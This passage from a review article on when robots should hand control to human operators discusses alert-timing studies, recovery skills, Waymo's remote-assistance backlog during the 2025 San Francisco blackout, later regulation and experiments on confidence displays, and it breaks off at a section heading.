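- The score-based system sends an alert if the predicted progress without help is below 0.2 and the predicted value of help is above 0.2, both on a scale from 0 to 1.
- LinUCB, a standard learning method, chooses the option with the best estimated immediate reward, plus a bonus for options it is unsure about.

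The simulated operators always responded at once. Their instructions came from models of novices and experts that Jiang and colleagues had trained on data from 27 people.

| System | Area explored with expert help | Area explored with novice help | Recovery time with expert help | Recovery time with novice help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 199 m² | 190 m² | 71 s | 101 s |
| Score-based | 219 m² | 205 m² | 44 s | 64 s |
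| LinUCB | 224 m² | 206 m² | 39 s | 57 s |
| Jiang and colleagues | 232 m² | 217 m² | 29 s | 41 s |

Like the cost rule, the score-based system considers both the robot and the operator. Its gain in explored area over the threshold system was nearly 60% of the new system's gain, for both novices and experts. A team that cannot train a more complicated system might therefore get much of the benefit from two good predictions and a simple rule.

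Predicting the value of help made less difference to the area explored with novices than with experts. With novice help, a robot whose network was trained to predict only its own progress explored 216 m², compared with 217 m² for the full system. With expert help, the areas were 225 m² and 232 m². But the simpler network also learned from rewards that depended on the results of past help, so this comparison does not show how well a robot would do with self-assessment alone.

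Progress after an alert does not prove that the help was necessary, since the robot might have recovered without it. To check this, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations from nearly the same starting conditions, once with help and once without. The robot explored 7.7 m² more with help (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0 m²). This difference is closer to the quantity the cost rule requires than progress after an alert is.

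They then tested the system with 20 people, mostly novices, who supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors. Each person completed three 10-minute sessions in random order while also checking the labels the robot gave to objects in its camera images.

| Average result | No alerts | Threshold alerts | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
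| Alerts that led to useful help | Not applicable | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With the learned alerts, the robot explored 14% more ground than with the threshold alerts and interrupted the operator less often. Operators also reported a lower workload. Recovery was about three seconds faster on average, but this difference could have been due to chance, as could the differences in operators' trust.

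The study gives good evidence that the timing of alerts matters with real operators. It gives weaker evidence that predicting how useful a particular operator will be helps, because participants did not try the score-based system or one that considered only the robot's own chances. The threshold system was also easy to beat, since it waited until the robot had been stuck or unproductive for at least 10 seconds.

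### Recovering without a human

A robot in trouble may be able to try a different action instead of carrying on or handing over control. If a ring has caught on the tip of a peg, for example, repeating the original movement may not help, but pushing the ring down might. The robot can try this first and call a person only if the push fails.

The cost rule extends to this choice. Return to the robot with a 0.75 chance of success and an attentive operator, for whom a handoff has an expected cost of 11. Suppose a recovery attempt costs 2 and, if it works, raises the robot's chance of finishing the task to 0.95. If it fails, the robot hands over. With a probability *q* that the recovery works, the expected cost is:

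2 + *q* × 5 + (1 − *q*) × 11

This is less than 11 if *q* is above one third. With the distracted operator, the robot's best alternative is to carry on at an expected cost of 25, so the recovery is worth trying if *q* is above 0.1. These figures assume that a failed attempt does no damage. If the robot might knock the peg over, *q* has to be higher for the recovery to be worth trying.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Recova*, built a system of this kind for two-armed robots. An AI agent first practises the task in a simulated copy of the workstation, finds ways in which it can fail and develops recovery skills. On the real robot, one neural network performs the task and another performs the recoveries. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general vision-language model, watches through four cameras and decides what to do:

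1. If the robot has stalled but the objects are still in order, a person demonstrates the task.
2. If something is out of place and the robot has learned a suitable recovery, it tries that recovery for up to 50 seconds.
3. If the recovery works, the robot starts the task again from the restored scene.
4. If the recovery fails, or the robot has not learned a suitable one, a person demonstrates how to fix the problem.

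The developers use the demonstrations to retrain the robot, so a handoff has a benefit that the simple cost rule leaves out. Under that rule, a robot with a 0.90 chance of success should keep control rather than hand over to the attentive operator, because carrying on costs 10 and a handoff costs 11. But if the operator's demonstration would prevent even one later handoff, the robot should hand over now.

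Liu and colleagues tested the robots on packing a pencil box, stacking rings, drawing a mahjong tile, and discarding one. The original robots succeeded in 19 of 80 trials (23.8%). After retraining on demonstrations and successful runs, they succeeded in 62 (77.5%), and with recovery skills added, 70 (87.5%). Most of the improvement therefore came from making the robots better at the tasks themselves. The recovery skills helped on all four tasks, but a difference of eight successes in 80 trials could be partly luck.

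On the only task measured, drawing a mahjong tile, humans took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round of data collection and in none of seven in the fourth. With only seven episodes, the true takeover rate in the fourth round could still plausibly be as high as 35%. Recovery skills can explain little of the fall, because the robot completed six of the seven fourth-round episodes without needing a recovery.

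With Recova, a robot that has learned a suitable recovery tries it without calculating whether it is worth trying, even if an attentive operator is ready to help and could finish sooner. Recova also responds to trouble that is already visible to the monitor. The monitor starts a check every 10 seconds and typically takes another 4.5 seconds to return a result, while the robot keeps working. This delay is acceptable for a ring stuck on a peg, but too long for a cup that is about to fall.

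In a later 14-minute session, one person supervised four workstations at once. The operator was in control for 11% of the stations' combined time, or about six of the 14 minutes. Recovery skills can reduce the number of handoffs, but the remaining ones may go to an operator who has been looking at another robot.

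## What happens when the human receives control?

A handoff helps only if the operator notices the request, works out what is happening around the robot and acts in time. An operator who has been looking at another robot begins with no current knowledge of the situation, and one who has been watching this robot may not be much better prepared.

### How long a takeover takes

In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*, Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2025) timed one part of a takeover. Their robot arm tightens a bolt that clamps two pipes together, a maintenance job at large scientific facilities. After each step, a remote operator approves the result, repeats the step or takes manual control with a haptic device, a stylus that moves the arm and lets the operator feel the forces on it. In 20 trials, the experimenters treated the arm's motorised bolt driver as broken, and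 the operator tightened the bolt using the stylus. The operator needed 3 to 10 seconds to take control.

Timing started when the operator stopped the arm, so these figures exclude the time needed to notice the problem and decide what to do. One experienced, specially trained person did all 20 trials, and a less practised operator who was busy with something else would probably need longer. Even a delay of 3 to 10 seconds would often be too long to prevent the failed grasps in Podolinsky and colleagues' tests, but the bolting arm stands still during that time.

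Once in control, the operator still has to fix the problem. Pagliara and colleagues cite a study of remote bolting at the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, where individual delays, mostly caused by small misalignments, lasted from 12 seconds to more than 10 minutes. For a supervisor with several robots, the time it takes to fix the problem may matter more than the time it takes to assume control, because the other robots have nobody to help them until the problem is fixed.

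### Losing track while watching

People who only monitor a machine tend to lose track of what it is doing, which human-factors researchers call being "out of the loop". A person who has been watching a robot has to work out from the display why it is where it is, which they would already know if they had been steering.

The bolting trials did not measure this loss, but their one failure shows a related problem. While the operator was tightening the bolt, one part of the arm hit another, and the operator never noticed, even though the screen showed the arm's full posture throughout. Pagliara and colleagues expect training to help more than extra displays would, and they plan to test this with several operators.

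The experimenters also tested a fault that a person had to spot. The robot's estimate of the bolt's position was about 4 cm off, and the operator stopped the arm and finished the approach manually. But the experimenters had assumed in advance that the operator would miss the error when approving the estimate and notice it only once the arm was moving. The trials therefore show that a person can recover from such an error with this equipment, but not how often a person would notice it.

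### Help on request

*On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared occasional human help with full manual control and with no help. Two robots had 25 minutes to clear six pieces of rubbish from a mock home. One used an arm to pick up the rubbish, and the other carried it to a collection point. A large language model planned their actions.

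In the on-demand version, the model could request help when the robot failed to find, grasp or place an object. The participant then operated the robot through a headset and told the model what they had done so that it could update its plan. Without such a report, the robot might go back to looking for a bottle that the operator had already moved. The experiment did not measure the effect of the reports separately from that of the physical help.

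Twelve people tried all three versions:

| Average number of items collected | Manual control throughout | Help on request | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Hard items | 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.0 |
| All six items | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.0 |

Both versions with human help clearly beat the one without. The difference between 2.7 and 1.6 could be due to chance, but with 12 people the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The zero for unaided robots is specific to this system. They often got stuck in loops, such as repeatedly searching for an object they had dropped without detecting the drop. The planner was OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and a newer model might escape some of these loops.

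Help on request did not clearly reduce the participants' workload, although some said it was less tiring. Everyone used manual control first, then help on request, then no help, so practice with the controls may have improved the results for help on request. Hasegawa and colleagues also report that participants sometimes typed instructions when the robot needed someone to operate it, and that operating errors made the robots collide, which wasted time.

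### Asking for one decision

A robot often needs much less help than having a human take over the driving. Waymo's software steers and brakes its robotaxis. When the software is unsure how to proceed, it sends a question to a remote assistance agent and can use or reject the answer. The agents do not drive the cars. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, only a separate US-based team that responds to crashes and other incidents can move a stopped vehicle. Tesla gives its remote staff more control. It told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, for the investigation *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), that they can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour.

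An operator who only answers a question doesn't have to line up a stylus or get used to a joystick, but still has to understand the scene. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. The car followed the agent's advice, although all seven companies that the office questioned had said their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

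The office also worries about signal delay, which Waymo put at 150 milliseconds one way for its US agents and 250 for those in the Philippines. A quarter of a second matters a great deal when someone is steering remotely, but less when a stationary car needs a yes-or-no answer, unless the scene is changing quickly. The stationary car's wait for a free agent can be hundreds of times longer than the signal delay.

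### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune reported. Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The software sometimes also requests confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the following week, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It attributes the trouble to a spike in confirmation requests, which created a backlog and left some cars standing in traffic.

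Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. The cars met the first dark signals around noon and had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above their usual level and took longer to answer. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up efforts to park the cars or call them back. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

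Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and people had to move it after the others. Some stops had other causes, such as traffic jams. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That is almost twice the number of Waymo cars in the area, so both figures probably count stops rather than cars.

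The delays were serious even with the lower figure. SFCTA lists an ambulance held up for 40 minutes and firefighters blocked on their way to two fires, one at the substation. KTVU reported in *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and that one waited on hold for 53 minutes.

According to Waymo, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. That account doesn't support outside experts' initial suspicion, reported in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that it looked like an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had problems. By Waymo's timeline, that would have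 been nearly an hour earlier. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had phoned the company's chief executive to ask for the cars to be taken off the road.

Many of the cars probably didn't need the answers they were waiting for. Waymo maintains that they recognised dark signals correctly in the vast majority of cases, and notes that without expert review nobody can be certain whether a stopped car needed help. On an ordinary day, false alarms cause little delay because an agent answers promptly.

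Waymo added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and staff can now mark a region as having a blackout. Cars there then have more information about the outage and send fewer requests.

### Why one event can overwhelm the staff

If 500 cars each ask one question an hour and an answer takes a minute, the answers take 500 minutes of work every hour, which keeps about 8 people busy. Some minutes are busier than others, but if the cars ask independently, a staff of 16 can handle all open questions simultaneously more than 99% of the time.

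Suppose an event raises the number of requests tenfold. Answering them would take 5,000 minutes of work an hour, enough for about 83 people, so the 16 on duty quickly fall behind. If each car drives for an average of six minutes after an answer before it sends another request, half the fleet will be waiting within about six minutes. The queue levels off only because waiting cars send no new requests. By then about 400 of the 500 cars are stopped, and each waits about 25 minutes for an answer.

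Cars' requests for help are not independent, because the cars share software and surroundings. If one car's software has low confidence about a dark traffic signal, the next car's probably will too, because it is the same software. Stopped cars also cause other cars to stop. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free particular cars first.

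Waymo has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If each answer took a minute, the agents could handle 4,200 requests an hour, or 1.4 per car. Outsiders can't tell whether this leaves much spare capacity, because all seven companies that Senator Markey's office asked refused to say how often their cars need assistance.

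Keeping 83 people on duty for the 500 cars would be expensive, since about 75 would be idle in a normal hour. But if hundreds of cars need help with the same problem, one person can resolve it for all of them, which is roughly what marking a blackout region does. This removes a human check at many junctions, so it is only as safe as the cars' own handling of dark signals. It also works only for problems that somebody foresaw, so a blackout marker will not help cars that have low confidence about flooded streets.

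Cars could also take the queue into account. Under the cost rule for handing over, a long wait is a reason against a handoff, so a car should ask for confirmation less readily when the staff are busy.

### When nobody answers

A robot that gets no answer needs something safe to do by itself. Several companies told Markey's office that cars are often designed to enter a "minimal risk condition" when they cannot reach remote staff in time, typically by pulling over to the side of the road. The office notes that this assumes the car can pull over without guidance. That may be hard in the conditions that made it request help.

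During the blackout, some of Waymo's cars waited in traffic lanes and at junctions. Smith wants the engineering standard for driving automation to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. The standard distinguishes level 4 cars, which must deal with trouble by themselves, from level 3 cars, which may rely on a person to take over. Smith says that a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not is arguably only level 3. If that is right, the remote staff are part of what makes the car safe, and a shortage of them is a safety problem as well as a service problem.

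Stopping can also be dangerous for passengers. Gioino (2026) reported in *Fortune* that on 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze at the same time in Wuhan, China, some on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. Caixin Global (2026) describes passengers getting out amid traffic, others stranded on an expressway, and minor collisions. The police reported no injuries and suspected a system failure, which had apparently triggered the cars' safety stops. Stopping would be sensible for one car on a quiet street, but it was a poor choice for a whole fleet with some cars on fast roads.

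A better fallback would depend on where the car is and what the rest of the fleet is doing. A car approaching a dark junction might turn into a side street and park, while one on an expressway might drive slowly to the next exit. Either manoeuvre can fail too, so the car would need to assess its chances of completing it in advance.

### What operators and regulators did in 2026

Waymo was slow to release figures. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company's representative told a conference with state officials on 9 January only of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. Waymo disclosed the 1,593 stops three weeks later. At a city hearing on 2 March, it apologised and described more training for its hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It would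 not tell the city supervisors how many remote staff it had per car or when it would have more capacity.

Later that month, Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate the industry's use of remote staff. California changed its rules on 28 April, and the California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026) calls the change the most significant update since 2018. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes qualification, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants. Companies must also report data on immobilised vehicles, and the DMV can limit the size of a company's fleet when public safety requires it.

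Better training might have prevented the wrong answer about the school bus, but it would have done little for the backlog in December. The state's power to limit fleets is more relevant to the backlog, because it can stop a company from running more cars than its staff can support. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal regulator, had asked for something similar after the blackout. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, both call for extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size.

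Other rules deal with emergency services. Automotive Fleet reports that local officials can now tell companies to keep out of an emergency area, and that a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. A separate state law gave companies until 1 July to provide a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a human within 30 seconds. According to CPUC (2026), staff at the Public Utilities Commission also asked Waymo for more information about keeping riders safe during disruptions, and Waymo supplied it in May.

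China reacted more drastically to the Wuhan failure and stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, as reported in S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

On 4 July, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours. Lurie, who had championed the city as the birthplace of self-driving cars, afterwards urged regulators and companies to "evolve as well" (KQED, 2026). Later that month, Congressman Kevin Mullin introduced a federal bill to standardise what autonomous vehicle companies do when their cars encounter emergency crews (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*).

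## Do operators allocate control better when the robot reports its competence?

A robotaxi's software determines when to send a question to a remote agent, while the supervisor of a search robot often has to decide when to take over. A report such as "bad confidence" is only advice, which the supervisor may ignore, misunderstand, or follow when it is wrong. Norton and colleagues therefore use separate measures for the robot's self-assessment, how the robot communicates it, and what the person understands.

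Studies of robots' competence reports measure up to three results: how often the task succeeds, when the human and the robot each drive, and how much people say they trust the robot. One can change without the others. For example, in Jiang and colleagues' outdoor trials, learned alerts improved exploration without clearly changing operators' trust. Better-timed handoffs can also fail to improve task success, because a supervisor can take over at the right moment and then drive badly.

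### Informed, random and missing reports

Conlon and colleagues tested reports of this kind in an online experiment with 155 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant had to get a simulated robot across a 31-by-8 grid. The map showed the robot, the goal and any obstacles near the robot, but unexplored areas stayed dark. Participants could switch between manual and automatic control at any time, or abort the task.

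Debris could make the robot slip into a neighbouring square, but only under automatic control. Entering a crater ended the task under either manual or automatic control. Manual driving was therefore safer for participants who watched the map, but it cost them money. They started each task with 5 bonus points and lost 0.1 for every manual move, 3 for aborting and all 5 for failing. Driving 30 squares by hand would leave a participant with 2 points, the same as aborting at the start.

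In some tasks, a sentence above the map gave the robot's assessment, such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". In half of the experiment's conditions, this report was based on 100 simulated runs. In the other half, the software picked one of the five confidence phrases at random. Every participant also did some tasks with no report. Some participants had a robot that drove well, while others had one that replaced about half of its planned moves with random ones.

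Fewer tasks ended in failure when the robot gave informed reports than when it gave none. Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate and give a Cramér's V of 0.22, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. But their test statistic of 19.8 for 904 tasks implies a smaller value, √(19.8 ÷ 904), or about 0.15. The test also treats the tasks as independent, although each person did about eight, so the result is less certain than its *p*-value of under 0.0001 suggests.

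Participants also aborted more tasks when they had a report, so some of the avoided failures may have become aborted missions instead of successes. Aborting kept 2 points and a success under automatic control kept 5, so aborting was the better choice if automatic control had less than a 40% chance of success and manual driving looked no better. A search team might also prefer an aborted mission to a lost robot, but the room would still be unsearched.

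The reports affected who drove, with people making a larger share of the moves after "bad" or "very bad" reports than after "good" or "very good" ones. However, Conlon and colleagues noticed that people tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. Two of the five random phrases expressed low confidence, so random reports could easily prompt someone to take over from a robot that was doing well, or to leave a struggling one alone. The statistical tests of task outcomes and trust left out the random reports, so they do not show how much harm those reports did.

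Some of the informed reports may also have been wrong. As Conlon and colleagues describe the method, the simulations used the robot's planned moves, even for robots that then moved randomly half the time. Those robots' reports would have been too optimistic, so the study may understate the benefit of an accurate report.

The evidence on trust is weaker. The abstract mentions "small increases in self-reported trust", but neither increase was statistically significant (*p* = 0.06 for trust in the robot's capability and 0.25 for trust in its reliability), even with one-sided tests, which make it easier for an increase to reach significance. Good driving raised both kinds of trust by at least one standard deviation.

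Conlon and colleagues suspect that participants rated the robot's driving and gave little thought to its reports. The reports' effects on trust may also have cancelled out, since an accurate report should raise trust on easy tasks and lower it on hard ones. A questionnaire after each group of four tasks would miss these changes even if the reports worked perfectly.

### What the control proportion misses

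Conlon and colleagues used the control proportion to measure who drove. This measure can show that people drove more after low reports, but not whether they took over in the right places. If two operators each make 10 of 40 moves, they get the same value, even if one steers through the debris, where manual control helps, and the other steers over open ground and lets the robot cross the debris.

The score can also be misleading when a task is aborted. An operator who reads "very bad confidence", lets the robot make three moves and then gives up would score +1, the value for complete reliance on the robot. As Conlon and colleagues acknowledge, the measure also assumes that the robot's competence stays the same throughout the task. It may therefore not suit longer missions in changing conditions.

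In a simulator, experimenters could instead restart the task from the same point, once with the robot driving and once with the person. Repeating this would show which of them does better from that point, which would let the experimenters count over-reliance and under-reliance separately. Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test when they compared replays with and without help.

### Whether the result has been repeated

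Later in 2022, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed) reported that a robot's self-assessment improved performance, helped people choose a level of autonomy and increased trust. Conlon's project page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, lists this paper and the earlier one under the same study of 155 people, so it is not an independent replication.

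An earlier experiment, which Israelsen and colleagues summarise, provides separate evidence. In it, 255 people on Mechanical Turk approved or cancelled deliveries by the simulated doughnut truck. They earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot if the gang caught the truck and lost a little if they cancelled. Some saw a report on the likely outcome, on the quality of the truck's planning, or on both, while a control group saw neither. The group that saw both reports completed more deliveries on average than the other groups.

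That group also reported slightly higher trust. Israelsen and colleagues see the small size of the increase as a good sign, because the task was hard and a large increase might have meant that people trusted the truck just because it displayed a report. This is plausible, but a small increase could also mean that the reports hardly affected trust. Participants could not drive the truck themselves, so the experiment shows that reports can help people decide whether to start a task, but it does not test whether reports help them decide when to take over during one.

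Israelsen and colleagues also cite *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* as a study of human participants with similar findings, but Conlon was the only operator in its demonstrations, and the paper itself calls for full studies with human subjects. In a later project, *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, 21 people did other tasks while working with a real ground robot that updated its self-assessment. The project page has no results, only a notice that more information will follow.

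Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder and their collaborators ran all these experiments. A replication by another group would be especially useful if it tested a real robot and compared accurate reports with random ones.

### How people read a success rate

Reports for household robots may look quite different, because a robot running on a vision-language-action model often has no simulator to produce a score. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how people without robotics training interpret two simpler kinds of information, success rates and descriptions of failures.

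They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who did not finish or repeatedly failed checks on whether they had read the information. The remaining 101 participants each considered 16 household tasks from published robot evaluations, such as moving a bottle of tea to a refrigerator. For each task, participants saw a photograph and up to four kinds of information, then rated their confidence in the robot and watched a video of an attempt. The software chose a video of a success or a failure according to the robot's real success rate.

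| Information | Example | Participants who found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on a similar task | The robot succeeded 4 times out of 5 | 84% |
| Estimated success rate on this task | The robot expects to succeed 1 time in 5 | 79% |
| Failure on a similar task | It grasped the can but then stopped | 71% |
| Likely failure on this task | It may pick up the wrong object | 63% |

Higher success rates made people more comfortable with the idea of the robot doing the task in their home. Descriptions of failures did not, but a report can be useful without increasing trust. Someone who learns that a robot may drop a vase, for example, has a reason to stand nearby and catch it.

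Of the four kinds of information, only the estimated success rate significantly improved people's predictions of whether the robot would succeed. With it, they were right 61.9% of the time, but someone who always predicted success would have been right about 66% of the time, because that was the robots' average success rate. The experimenters had measured these success rates and presented them as the robot's own forecasts, so they were probably more accurate than the estimates most robots could produce.

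The comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants, though, because Sheidlower and colleagues inferred yes-or-no predictions instead of asking for them. They counted agreement with "I am confident the robot will be able to successfully perform this task" as predicting success, and any other answer as predicting failure. A person who saw an estimate of 60% could sensibly choose "neutral" and be counted as predicting failure.

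People may also have been too confident when they gave the highest confidence rating, since the estimated success rate in those cases averaged only about 76%. But the ratings didn't correspond to specific success rates, and some people may consider 76% good enough for moving a banana.

Thirty-one participants said they preferred to rely on past results and 30 on the robot's forecasts, with some using both. Nineteen said a past result was useful only if the earlier task was similar enough. Many also wanted other information, such as how fast the robot worked, how serious a failure might be and whether the robot could recover.

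Concerns about damage were more personal when people saw a robot in front of them. In a smaller study in a university lobby, 14 people watched a robot arm put soup cans on a shelf. One worried about a can falling on their ceramic tile floor, and another asked whether a failure would damage anything or anyone. A success rate alone doesn't show whether a failure would do damage, which the cost rule for handoffs depends on.

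Neither study let people take control, so the results show what information people understand and want, but not whether that information would improve handoffs.

### Displays that changed little

People can like a confidence display that does not help them. In *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, Ingram, Moreton and colleagues (2021) asked 74 people to check a neural network's labels for 160 images. Half the labels were wrong, and half the images were cropped and blurred. Each participant used four versions of the display, which showed either no confidence information, a coloured label (red, yellow or green), a percentage, or a bar graph of the network's five most likely labels.

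| Confidence display | Average trust, 0–100 | Labels accepted | Time per image | Participants' favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 46% | 16.4 s | 7% |
| Coloured label | 45.6 | 45% | 17.1 s | 17% |
| Percentage | 47.5 | 46% | 18.2 s | 26% |
| Bar graph | 45.3 | 47% | 19.2 s | 50% |

Ingram and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in trust. This alone would not mean that the displays failed, because a good display should increase trust in correct labels and reduce it in wrong ones. But the displays did not make people distinguish more sharply between the two, even when the images were blurred and advice should have been most useful.

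Participants relied much more on what they could see. They accepted 87% of the correct labels and 7% of the wrong ones when the images were clear, but 60% and 31% when the images were blurred. The bar graph was the most popular display but also the slowest, which would matter more to someone supervising a moving robot than to someone checking photographs. A later doctoral thesis, *Calibrating trust between humans and artificial intelligence systems* (2023), also reports inconclusive results and some preference for more complicated displays.

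Other experiments found clearer effects. Ingram and colleagues report that in a 2016 study by Verame and colleagues, people accepted more decisions from an automated document reader when it displayed "very high" confidence than when it displayed "medium" or "low". People responded to the confidence labels, as they did in the grid world, but the study does not show that the labels improved their decisions.

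A 2013 experiment by Desai and colleagues is closer to the search robot, because participants worked with a mobile robot whose reliability changed. Icons showed whether the robot's confidence was high, medium or low. Ingram and colleagues say the icons helped people align their trust with the robot's performance, but Desai and colleagues concluded that the feedback changed how people divided control, independently of their trust. If so, a trust questionnaire might not measure the main benefit of reporting confidence.

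### Number, phrase or request for help

No format for reporting competence is clearly best. Ingram and colleagues compared several formats directly, but their participants were checking images. Most of the robot studies tested one format each, with different tasks and participants, so comparing the formats has to rely partly on what information each can give the operator.

A percentage preserves the most detail and lets operators set their own limits. One participant in Sheidlower and colleagues' study felt that anything below 70% was "iffy". But people will probably read any percentage as a chance of success, which is misleading if the number is a margin score.

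A phrase is quick to read, but the operator cannot see the cut-offs behind it. A score 80% of the way up the scale was "good" in the grid-world experiment and "very good" in the event-triggered demonstrations. An operator who moved from the first system to the second could become more willing to leave the robot in control without any change in its competence. Phrases can still be useful if each one implies a response. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* suggests that a supervisor might respond to "fair" confidence by watching more closely without taking over.

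A request for help requires the least interpretation, and it can depend on whether help is likely to work, as Jiang and colleagues' learned alerts did. A supervisor with several robots probably needs such requests, because reading one robot's score takes attention away from the others. But operators may take the absence of a request to mean that all is well. A robot that fails silently would then get even less attention than one with no self-assessment. Showing a score in the background and alerting the operator only when they should act might reduce this risk but would not remove it, because the score can be wrong too.

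In an experiment that Ingram and colleagues cite, Selkowitz and colleagues (2017) found that people trusted a robotic squad member more as it gave them more information about its situation, but trust did not rise further in the condition with the most information.

### Before the task or during it

A report before the task can help an operator decide whether to start, or plan where to pay attention. But it can become dangerous if conditions change, because an operator who has just read "very good confidence" may watch the robot less closely. In their grid-world experiment, Conlon and colleagues gave reports only at the start, so they could not measure the effect of updates.

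Frequent updates reduce this problem but take time and attention. The event-triggered paper suggests that a Mars rover might reassess itself after small surprises, because a mistake could end its mission, while a food delivery robot might wait for larger ones to avoid delays. Updates can also interrupt the operator, so one that arrives while they are helping another robot may be useful only if it is urgent.

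A much older study gives some of the best evidence for updates. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator with a decision aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence change as conditions changed. The second group had fewer icing-related stalls, estimated the aid's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. This supports showing people how competent a system is now instead of only its average reliability. But the aid only gave advice, so the study did not test handoffs of control.

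### From a grid world to a collapsed building

The pilots' results suggest that confidence reports can help trained people as well as online volunteers. But several features of the grid world made the reports easier or more rewarding to follow than they would be on a real search mission.

Taking over was unusually safe because debris did not affect manual driving. Real robots can be harder to control. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), which covers 16 real-world search and rescue missions, an operator recalls times when the team lacked confidence in the autonomy, took over, and "caused the robots to roll over and damage hardware". Even an accurate report of low competence could make the result worse if it prompted such a takeover.

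The grid-world robot also had an exact model of the grid, including its hazards, so when it drove according to plan, its simulations had none of the errors that an unfamiliar building would cause. On a real mission, the operator might follow a mistaken report, as people followed the random reports.

Participants could give the grid-world robot their full attention, but real supervisors often have other work. Some laboratory studies add a second task. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021), operators used a remotely controlled robot to search for a victim while another task appeared on a second laptop. A competence report might be more valuable then, because the operator has less time to judge the robot from its video, but the operator is also more likely to miss the report.

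Finally, trained operators know more about their robots than volunteers do. Those in the search and rescue missions learned to trust the autonomy over time, and they learned faster when they watched the robots complete courses similar to ones they had driven themselves. An experienced operator may recognise an inaccurate report that a volunteer would follow, or may ignore an accurate one because the robot has always succeeded before. Participants in the grid-world experiment had too few tasks with reports to show either effect. A test with trained operators would need enough missions for them to learn how accurate the reports are, including some in which following the report is a mistake.

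## Should self-assessment replace operator trust or be combined with it?

An operator who trusts a robot because it has always succeeded before may ignore its accurate report of low confidence. Designers can prevent this by letting the robot hand over control regardless of the operator's opinion of it. But that opinion may be based on information the robot lacks. Existing systems deal with this problem in three ways.

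In some robots, self-assessment alone determines when to hand off control. Ren and colleagues' robot, for example, asks for help whenever more than one option passes its threshold, whether or not the person trusts it. Few researchers defend this as a general principle, but many robots work this way.

In other systems, the self-assessment informs a person who decides. Conlon and colleagues designed their confidence reports for this purpose. Israelsen and Ahmed compare the robot with a human subordinate, who is expected to keep a supervisor informed.

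The remaining option is a rule that uses both signals, so that the more the operator trusts the robot, the less confident the robot has to be to stay in control.

### Roehr and Shi's rule

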